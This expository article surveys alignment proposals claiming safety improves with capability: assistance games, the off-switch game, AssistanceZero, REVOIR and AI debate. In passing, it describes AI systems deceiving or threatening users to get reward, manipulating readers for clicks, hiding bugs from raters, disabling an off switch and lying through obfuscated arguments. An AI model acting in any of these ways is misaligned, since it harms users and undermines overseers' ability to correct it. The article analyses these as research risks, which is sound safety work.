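# Alignment Proposals That Claim Safety Improves with Capability, and What Breaks the Claim

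## What it means for safety to improve with capability

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want. Many of the worries behind it grow with capability, meaning how well a system predicts, plans, argues or optimises, because a system that pursues the wrong goal does more harm the better it is at reaching goals. Supporters of three families of proposals (assistance games, debate and amplification), however, hold that under the right design a more capable system gives people a better outcome, or at least one that is no less safe.

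In *The Future of AI*, his 2021 lecture slides for a course at the University of California, Berkeley, Stuart Russell wrote "Smarter AI => worse outcome" for machines with a fixed objective and "Smarter AI => better outcome" for assistance games, in which a machine works towards a person's goals without knowing them in advance. He drew the same contrast in his slides for a 2020 talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" and then the opposite.

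Neither slogan is about intelligence in general. Russell's Berkeley slides list, among several poor reasons for not worrying about advanced AI, the idea that smarter machines will automatically be benevolent and act in the best interests of humans. Beneath it he listed Antarctic krill, bacteria and aliens as others whose interests such a machine might just as well serve. In his view, whether more intelligence helps depends on the machine's design.

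### The fixed-objective design

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". As Russell explained in *If We Succeed* (2022), people define an objective and the machine works out how to reach it. A route planner starts with a destination and a cost for each road, and searches for the cheapest path. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from numerical rewards, looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

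R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, which come from a reward function R that the designers supply. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The sum reflects what people want only through R. A more capable machine gets closer to the maximum sum, which is good for people only to the extent that R matches what they want. R does match in chess and Go, because the rules define winning, and Russell accepts the standard model for such cases. In the real world, he sees "very little chance" that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly.

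Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in the Greek myth who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His wish was clear and it was granted, so his food, his drink and his family turned to gold as well. A god less able to grant the wish would have done him less harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, quotes Russell as saying that the risk lies in deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, with results that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to undo.

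Toby Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, still uses the name for what may follow when someone gives an advanced AI system a poorly thought-out prompt. In October 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model because tests had shown it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information afterward, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports him saying that the standard model worked well in the laboratory. A robot that can only roll around a building and greet visitors can do little that people don't expect. He also called perfect alignment, in which a machine knows exactly what people want, unattainable; assistance games start with a machine that lacks this knowledge.

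Russell's usual everyday example is the algorithm that selects content on a social media platform. The company rewards it for clickthrough, the rate at which users click on what they see. Russell argues that a capable algorithm learns what people like, but also learns that it can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict.

Capability matters here because an algorithm that maximises clicks may start to change a reader's tastes once it can plan further ahead. As an invented example, suppose a reader with mixed tastes sees 100 items a day and clicks on 10, while a reader with narrow, settled tastes clicks on 30. An algorithm that looks only one click ahead doesn't try to change the mixed reader's tastes. An algorithm that plans over a year can spend a month showing items that earn only 5 clicks a day but narrow those tastes. It loses 150 clicks that month,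 then makes up the loss in about eight days.

This argument about incentives is stronger than the evidence that platforms work this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell states flatly that such algorithms learn to manipulate users, but his source is a magazine article he co-wrote. He is more careful about the wider consequences, saying the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. In his Berkeley slides, he also recounts an exchange with "FB", evidently Facebook. FB said that one would have to be extremely stupid to deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective. When Russell brought up clickthrough, FB replied that the company had stopped using clickthrough as the sole objective a couple of years earlier because it was the wrong objective.

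Clickthrough is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Designers use proxies when what they care about is slow or impossible to measure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to collect and may track long-term benefit to society quite well. But an AI system that maximises reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

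A bad proxy is one form of misspecification, which is any mismatch between what a system assumes and what is true. The false assumption may be about the objective, as with Midas, about the human (for instance, that people always choose what is best for them), or about the world (for instance, that a sensor reads correctly). A design can remove the error about the objective and still contain an error about the human.

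### Kinds of capability

The word "smarter" covers abilities that need not grow together. Russell himself rejects a single scale of machine intelligence, since a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. Four abilities matter for these proposals: inferring what people want from what they do and say, optimising (finding actions that score highly on some objective), persuading people, and checking (finding the faults in an answer or a plan).

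Better inference can help an assistant serve a person's own goals, but it can equally help a click-maximising algorithm find the headline that a tired reader will not resist. So the claim that better inference makes people better off assumes that the system's objective is good for them.

A system can get better at optimising without its user getting better at checking its work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on both debate and amplification, gives an example in Arbital's *Scalable AI control*. A user holds a button that controls the reward of a reinforcement learning system, asks it to do tasks and presses the button when it succeeds. This works fine with a weak system. But if the system becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell an excellent plan from one that merely looks excellent, so the reward goes to plans that look good. And because the system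 maximises the reward signal rather than the user's actual approval, a stronger system is also more liable to deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed.

Persuasion is the most awkward of the four. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training AI systems to convince a human judge, and they concede that this sounds dangerous because it resembles training for deception. More persuasive systems help the judge only if the added skill helps the side with the truth more than it helps the opposing side.

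A claim that safety improves with capability has to specify which kind of capability. Christiano makes a similar point about safety techniques. He writes that there is "no unified spectrum" of capability along which AI advances, and that it only makes sense to ask whether a technique can cope with a particular kind of progress. He counts faster computers, better optimisation strategies and richer classes of models as easy cases.

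### Improvement, threshold and preservation

Let V(c) stand for how good the outcome is for people when a system of capability c runs under a given design. The improvement claim is that V(c₂) ≥ V(c₁) whenever c₂ > c₁, meaning that a more capable system under the same design leads to an outcome at least as good for people.

The claim that safety improves with capability is demanding because it covers every increase in capability. Proving that a perfect system would give a good outcome does not establish it, since outcomes could get worse for a long stretch before they get better. Irving and colleagues' debate proposal has this gap. Their theoretical results describe debaters who play optimally, but they point out that no practical system will do so, so what matters is how merely good debaters behave.

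A weaker claim, the threshold claim, is that more capability improves safety only once some condition is met. For example, better lawyers on both sides help a jury reach the right verdict, provided the jurors can follow the trial. Below the threshold, more capability may make no difference or may even make things worse, as when better lawyers confuse the jurors more. Anyone who relies on a threshold claim needs to know where the threshold is and whether people are above it.

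A preservation claim is weaker in another respect. If it is true, some safe trait of the system survives as capability grows but doesn't get stronger. A firm that puts an honest bookkeeper in charge of a larger office hopes for the same honesty as before, not more. The system may become far more useful over time, but its safety can be no better than it was at the start.

In *A possible stance for AI control research*, on Arbital, Christiano defines scalable approaches as those that continue to work "just as well (and preferably better)" as AI improves. His minimum is close to preservation, and the words in brackets express a hope for improvement. He rules out techniques that will eventually break down and those that need a steady supply of new insights to keep pace. He would accept a fixed amount of extra work, or a technique that makes future systems 1 per cent harder to deploy.

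A technique can be safe without being scalable in Christiano's sense, because he measures success by the difference between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. His example is a car that learns to drive by imitating a human driver. Better learning algorithms do not make the car more dangerous, but a faithful imitation includes the hundreds of milliseconds a human takes to react to brake lights. As other methods improve, the imitator falls behind and the difference grows. For systems that learn from explicit feedback, Christiano proposes asking whether the technique would still work if the system literally chose whatever output gets the most reward, an extreme test that the reward button fails.

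In *Robustness to Scale*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2018) split the question into three parts, one of which is whether a design is robust to scaling up. A design has this property if it does not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. His check, which resembles Christiano's, is to ask what would happen if the system really did maximise what it optimises. For example, designers might restrict a system so that the easiest way to reach its goal has a welcome side effect, but a stronger system could then find a way around the restrictions.

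Robustness to scaling down means that a design does not depend on the system being strong enough. Garrabrant imagines a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. It behaves well if the predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, the errors may multiply as the system combines many predicted people, until it is pursuing something close to a random goal. He asks only that a weakened system fail gracefully, even if it no longer works. This is a concern for any claim that safety improves with capability, because if safety comes from capability, weaker systems lack it, and every strong system has weaker predecessors that somebody may use.

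Robustness to relative scale concerns differences in strength between the parts of a system. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a suggester that grows much stronger than the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A commenter on the post, adamShimi, doubted that this matters as much as the other kinds of robustness to scale, since parts that learn by the same method will usually be similarly strong. That reply works for two debaters, which Irving and colleagues propose to run on the same network because a debater who is too strong might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, but it does not work for the human judge, whom the debaters are meant to surpass.

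### What the three proposals claim

In all three proposals, the system gets information about what people want from their behaviour or judgement while it learns or acts, instead of starting with a written objective. The hope is that this will keep working as the system becomes more capable.

Russell claims that the smarter a machine is, the better it will serve people, provided it aims to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain about them and treats human behaviour as evidence of them. This is an improvement claim, and it depends on the machine's ability to infer preferences from behaviour. The result he cites in support shows only that the machine's value to people is not negative, under certain assumptions about its prior (the probabilities it gives to possible human preferences before it sees any evidence).

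Irving and colleagues claim that when two AI systems argue before a judge, lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the best play yields honest information far beyond what the judge could find alone. They write that there is "some threshold of judge performance" beyond which only the models' ability limits debate in practice, and they leave it to experiment whether human judges are above that threshold.

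Christiano and colleagues claim that, through amplification, a person working with several copies of a model can supervise the training of a better model, and that repeating this step extends human supervision to tasks no person could judge unaided. For safety, this is a preservation claim, because capability is supposed to rise with each round while the original person's aims carry over from one model to the next.

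## Assistance games: a better assistant learns better what people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a machine that work towards the same goal, which only the human knows. In *AI*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) described a search of more than a decade for a problem to give a machine such that people would be happy with the solution "no matter how well it solves it". A fixed objective fails this test. Russell thinks assistance games can pass it because the machine's score is how well things go for the human, so a machine that plays the game better does more for the human.

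### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal definition. The two players are a human and a robot, where "robot" can mean any AI system. The game consists of:

- a set S of states, the situations the world can be in
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and a set for the robot, Aᴿ
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions
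- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive, where the parameter θ stands for what the human wants
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ, as in ordinary reinforcement learning

At the start, only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

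*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with cooking. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. Here θ is the recipe, and the robot has to work it out from the ingredients the human prepares.

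Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. If a robot watched someone make coffee and adopted the reward function it inferred, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot tries to increase the human's reward, so it makes coffee for the human.

The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it currently gives to each possible value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the players can ignore the rest of the history. This turns a two-player problem into a planning problem for one decision-maker. That problem is still hard, because the planner has to consider what the human would do under every possible θ. In the cooking game, with four actions per player and two recipes, the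 planner has 4² × 4 = 64 combinations to check at each step. With ten recipes, it would have over four million. Malik and colleagues' method calculates the human's reply to each robot plan, so the planner only has to search over the robot's four actions.

### Why teaching and asking are good play

The shared reward leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, although the definition includes no separate reward for either. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

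A robot that learns nothing from the human's move does best by making 50 of each item, which is worth 50, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. If the human makes two of whichever item they prefer, a robot that sees two staples can conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Making 90 staples is then worth 67.5 on average, over a third more than the 50 it could get without learning from the human's move.

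The human can do better still by choosing the move for its effect on the robot. A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples, so making two staples is worth 1.02 and making one of each is worth 1. But two staples lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this human, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.1 from the robot's move. In optimal play the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At these limits, both choices give the same total value. When θ is 51/92, for example, the 92 paperclips the two players could make between them are worth 51, the same as 51 of each item.

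Asking questions is a good strategy for the robot for a similar reason. If the answer could change what the robot does next, and asking has little downside, the robot expects to serve the human better by asking first. When the robot defers, it proposes an action and lets the human decide, which works like asking a yes-or-no question.

A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can miss much of what the human tells it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a class of games in which several actions are equally good for the task but can signal different goals. If the human chooses among them to teach the robot the goal, and the robot interprets the choice that way, it learns the goal in a single step. Standard methods, which consider only how well an action serves the task, can improve only up to a limit.

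### Why capability helps

The office example also shows how inference and planning work together. A robot that can make 90 of one item but learns nothing from the human's move produces a value of 50, as does a robot that interprets the move perfectly but can only make 50 of each. A robot with both abilities produces 67.5.

Better inference helps by bringing the robot's belief closer to the true θ. After each human action, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

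new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(action | θ)

The second factor is the rationality model, the assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. Suppose someone picks the drink they prefer four times out of five, and the robot starts with even odds on whether they prefer tea or coffee. Each time the person picks coffee, the odds that they prefer it quadruple, reaching 64 to 1 after three coffees in a row. A more capable robot can also learn from weaker evidence, such as a half-finished cup of tea, and reach the same confidence sooner.

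The general argument is about the value of information. Let W(b) be the expected reward of the best plan available to a robot with belief b:

W(b) = max over plans a of Σ b(θ) R(a; θ)

Suppose the robot can make an observation o before it acts, and let bₒ be its belief afterwards. Then

Σ P(o) W(bₒ) ≥ W(b)

The robot expects to do at least as well with the observation as without it, because it could always ignore what it saw and carry out its original plan, which would give it W(b) on average. It changes its plan only when another one looks better given the observation, and this can only raise the average. Free information therefore never has negative expected value, and its expected value is zero when no possible observation would change the plan.

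*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for language-based assistants that can ask questions. The proof assumes that asking changes only what the assistant knows, and that the assistant can take the same actions before and after the answer. A question can still be a bad idea if the burden of asking it outweighs the value of the answer.

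Better inference lets the robot learn more from the same human behaviour, and better planning gives it more plans to choose from. In both cases the robot can still do what a weaker robot would have done, so if its beliefs are well founded, a more capable robot does at least as well for the human on average. This is the improvement claim V(c₂) ≥ V(c₁).

The same mathematics applies to an algorithm that maximises clicks, so the result is good for people only because R is the human's own reward.

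There is also a limit to what greater ability can achieve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant learning to coordinate over many rounds. In each round the human sees the current θ and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before it responds. They found efficient learning methods that bring the pair's average reward to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, as the number of rounds grows. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. So even when the human and the assistant fully share a goal, a more capable assistant may improve the outcome without coming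 close to the best one.

### The off-switch game

Deferring matters most for safety when the human's decision is whether to stop the machine. The same four researchers who defined the assistance game studied this case. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot three options:

1. It can carry out an action straight away and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative.
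2. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

The human knows U and the robot has only a belief about it. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U over the good cases, with every bad case replaced by 0. Theorem 1 gives Δ, the robot's gain from waiting compared with the better of its other two options:

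Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) } ≥ 0

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting directly. Neither can be negative, so a robot that faces a rational human never does better by disabling the switch. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, Δ is strictly greater than 0, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone even if it is confident that the action is good.

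The size of Δ depends on how much the robot already knows. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1, so acting directly has an expected value of 1. The gain from waiting is the chance that the human stops the action, multiplied by the average harm this prevents.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the human stops the action | Average harm prevented | Gain from waiting |
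|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |

When the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain from waiting becomes nearly a hundred times smaller. It stays above zero while any uncertainty remains, but a delay that leaves the human worse off by 0.01 would outweigh a gain of 0.004. The robot has less reason to wait because it has less to learn. If its belief is accurate, this does little harm, since the human would rarely have stopped it anyway. But people then rely less on the off switch and more on the robot being right about what they want. The robot can lose its incentive to wait altogether if the human makes mistakes or its prior is wrong.

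Russell also finds that a robot will generally leave a feature of the world as it is if it doesn't know how people value that feature. Even if it knows nothing about their preferences, it will still take actions that give people more options.

### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described them as primarily a tool for analysis. He said that building existing AI systems as players of an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough. His objection was about capability, since a robot that is poor at inferring goals gets little of the benefit that the theory predicts.

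*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tried the approach on a much larger problem. In its version of Minecraft, a human builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. The goal θ is the finished house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

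An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong and lost points. The reward was also hard to learn from because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the blocks of the finished house and the human's next action, so the search can take both into account.

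In tests with a simulated human, on houses that were not in the training data, the basic PPO assistant built 0 per cent of the house. The best PPO variant built 7 per cent, but the researchers had rewarded it only for its own actions and added an incentive to place the right blocks, so it was no longer solving the assistance game. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent. It also cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158, while the pair completed more of the house. AssistanceZero and the basic PPO assistant trained on the same shared reward with the same simulated human, so the gap between them is direct evidence that a better player of the game can be a better assistant. However, this comparison covers only one step up in ability, and the weaker assistants were mostly useless rather than harmful.

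Training needed a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, partly on the basis of 18 recorded sessions with five people:

- Two models chose actions to maximise reward. They built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly.
- Three imitated the recordings. They predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors added up.
- Three combined imitation with planning. They predicted people's actions nearly as well as the imitators and built at a similar speed to real people.

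The researchers used a human model that combined imitation with planning in the rest of their experiments. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the training of language models. One learned to predict a human builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next piece of code. The other started as a copy of the first assistant and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. Each saved the simulated human only about 4 or 5 of 245 actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns to produce answers that people rate highly. They thought it would be hard to apply because people can't easily judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

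Real people built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a helpfulness scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the other misplaced ones.

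Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception. Under RLHF, the reward depends on how a person rates the answer. If a coding assistant writes a program with a bug that the rater doesn't notice, it still gets full reward and may learn to hide bugs rather than fix them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ. Suppose θ is a set of tests the program should pass, including some that the user never sees. The bug then lowers the assistant's reward whether or not the user notices it, so the assistant gains nothing by hiding it.

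This works only if the training process can calculate the true reward. In Minecraft that is easy, because a program can compare the blocks with the plan. For open-ended conversations, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second language model could judge whether the assistant had completed the user's task. Here they claim only that there would be "less incentive for deception", and an assistant that could fool the judge would still have some incentive to do so.

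### Language models that decide when to ask

In 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied the framework to language models with REVOIR, a method that needs no extra training. When a request is ambiguous, the model lists several things the user might mean and gives each one a weight. It then simulates how the user would answer a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its response. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

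In one test, an assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences, depending on whether its examples included that type of user. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

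In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, the researchers compared REVOIR with a variant that asked whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, REVOIR reached its best accuracy with about 5.6 questions per conversation. The variant asked as many as 9 and never matched that accuracy, because it kept clarifying what the user meant even when this would no longer improve the answer. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections.

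The same experiments show that more reasoning doesn't produce this behaviour by itself. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4-mini a standard prompt that let it choose between asking and answering. When they raised its reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. They think it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the request as it had interpreted it. In this case greater capability made the assistant less likely to check what the user wanted, which fits Russell's view that the benefit depends on the design.

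Language models simulated the users in these tests, although human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also relies on a single language model to infer what the user means, simulate the replies and score the results. If that model consistently misses something about users, the error may affect all three steps.

Other researchers have adopted parts of the approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rates a question by how far the answer shifts the model's belief towards the user's true goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that fills in predictable text and leaves important design decisions to the programmer, without inferring the programmer's goals. This gives up some of the benefit of knowing what the user wants but avoids the harm from guessing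 wrong.

### What the argument assumes

The improvement claim for assistance games depends on three assumptions about the human and the robot's beliefs.

The robot needs an accurate model of how rationally people act. A robot that assumes people never make mistakes might conclude that someone who lost at chess wanted to lose. Malik and colleagues' method allows for human error, but the robot has to know how likely each error is. If it has these probabilities wrong, better inference can make it more confident in a false conclusion.

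The robot's prior also has to give some probability to what the human actually wants. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there. If the robot in the cooking game considers only sandwiches and soup, and the human wants a tomato salad, every tomato the human prepares makes the robot more certain that the human wants soup.

Finally, the human's actions have to carry information about θ. If the human would act the same way whatever they wanted, the robot's belief never changes. In the off-switch game, suppose the human ignores U and presses the switch at random one time in ten. For an action with an expected value of 1, waiting is then worth 0.9, and the robot does better by acting without asking.

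## Debate: stronger debaters expose each other's errors

An assistance game works well when people's behaviour reveals what they want. On a hard question, their behaviour may reveal little because they don't know the answer themselves. Someone choosing between two transport plans for a city can want the better plan but not know which it is. Debate is a proposal for such cases. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to look for faults in the other's case. Supporters expect a debater attacking a lie to beat an equally strong one defending it, even though greater strength helps both.

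Irving and colleagues motivate debate by comparing how hard different tasks are to supervise. People can label pictures for a system to copy. They can't demonstrate a backflip for a simulated robot with an unfamiliar body, but they can recognise a good one and reward it. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be subtly wrong, and so may the reply. In debate, the exchange continues until a person can decide.

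### The game

The basic game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

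The debaters choose their own answers, so both can give the true one if it is the easiest to defend. A debater can win by showing that just one of the opponent's points is wrong.

The debaters learn by self-play, as programs have learned Go. A system debates a copy of itself and adjusts to win more often. Because human time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the training debates. After training, users need only the opening answer, so the debate doesn't have to be run.

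The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so a liar would lose to an equally able opponent. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings but not others.

Go shows why stronger players might help a weak judge. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can have two copies of AlphaZero play out the rest of the game and then count the score. The result is good evidence about the move if the players are very strong, but not if they are weak, because either of them may have blundered later.

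### One line of argument for a whole tree

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice can't think of a reply, so she resigns and Bob wins.

The judge has heard nothing about flights, jet lag or the cost of the trip. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell describe other ways this debate could have gone. In one, Alice objects that Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that the judge would rather be too hot than too cold. Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. If each of six turns allowed ten possible statements, there would be a million possible debates, and the judge would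 hear only one.

That debate can represent the other possible debates because skilled debaters chose it. Alice would have used a better objection than the passport if she had one, so when she loses on the passport, the judge can infer that her other objections would have lost too. This inference becomes safer as the debaters become more capable, because a weak debater might have overlooked the winning objection.

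The rules have to support the inference. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. The debate also has to continue until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped as soon as the answer seemed obvious might have chosen Alaska without learning about the expedited service.

### A judge who checks only one step

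To study how much debate could expand the range of questions a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assumed the debaters have unlimited computing power.

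Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one adviser proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. With two debaters, the judge can settle a question q whose answer is "yes" exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

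In words, Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge rules for her. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

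A halving argument shows how a judge can settle a dispute about a calculation too long to check. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a million-step calculation in which each state determines the next, and the judge can check only one step.

1. Alice gives the final state and the state after 500,000 steps.
2. Bob says which half contains an error.
3. Alice gives the state in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue in this way.

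The disputed stretch shrinks to 500,000 steps, then 250,000, then 125,000. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 rounds leave a single step for the judge to check. A calculation with a billion steps would take only about 30 rounds.

If Alice's final state is false, the disputed stretch starts with a true state and ends with a false one. Bob can preserve this by choosing the first half when her midpoint is false and the second half when it is true. Repeating this narrows the dispute to a single step, and the judge can see that its second state doesn't follow from the first. If Alice is honest, every step is correct, so Bob loses whichever halves he chooses.

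*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In the paper's version, Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a circuit, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed output and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, that comes to about 23 bits. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

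Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude only that, in theory, the ability and training of the debaters can be the only limit, even if the judge is much weaker. The halving argument also has a gap when each step involves chance, because Alice can choose outcomes that look plausible one at a time but are extremely improbable together.

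### An honest debater with limited time

To play the halving game well, Bob has to know the true state at each midpoint, so he has to run the calculation himself. He could run a million steps, but not 2¹⁰⁰. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In a debate between real debaters, a liar might use an obfuscated argument, which contains a faulty step that neither side can find.

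*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore sets a stricter requirement. The honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The formal definition uses two probabilities, c and s, with c > ½ > s. If the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice convinces the judge of it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the correct answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts "yes" to at most s, whatever Alice does.

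"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" treats human judgement as a black box. People can say whether a study has a clear flaw, for example, but nobody can write down the exact rule they use. In the paper's protocols, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her work. The other, Bob, points to one step, and people judge only that step. For a task with T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, which is not much more than doing the task. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

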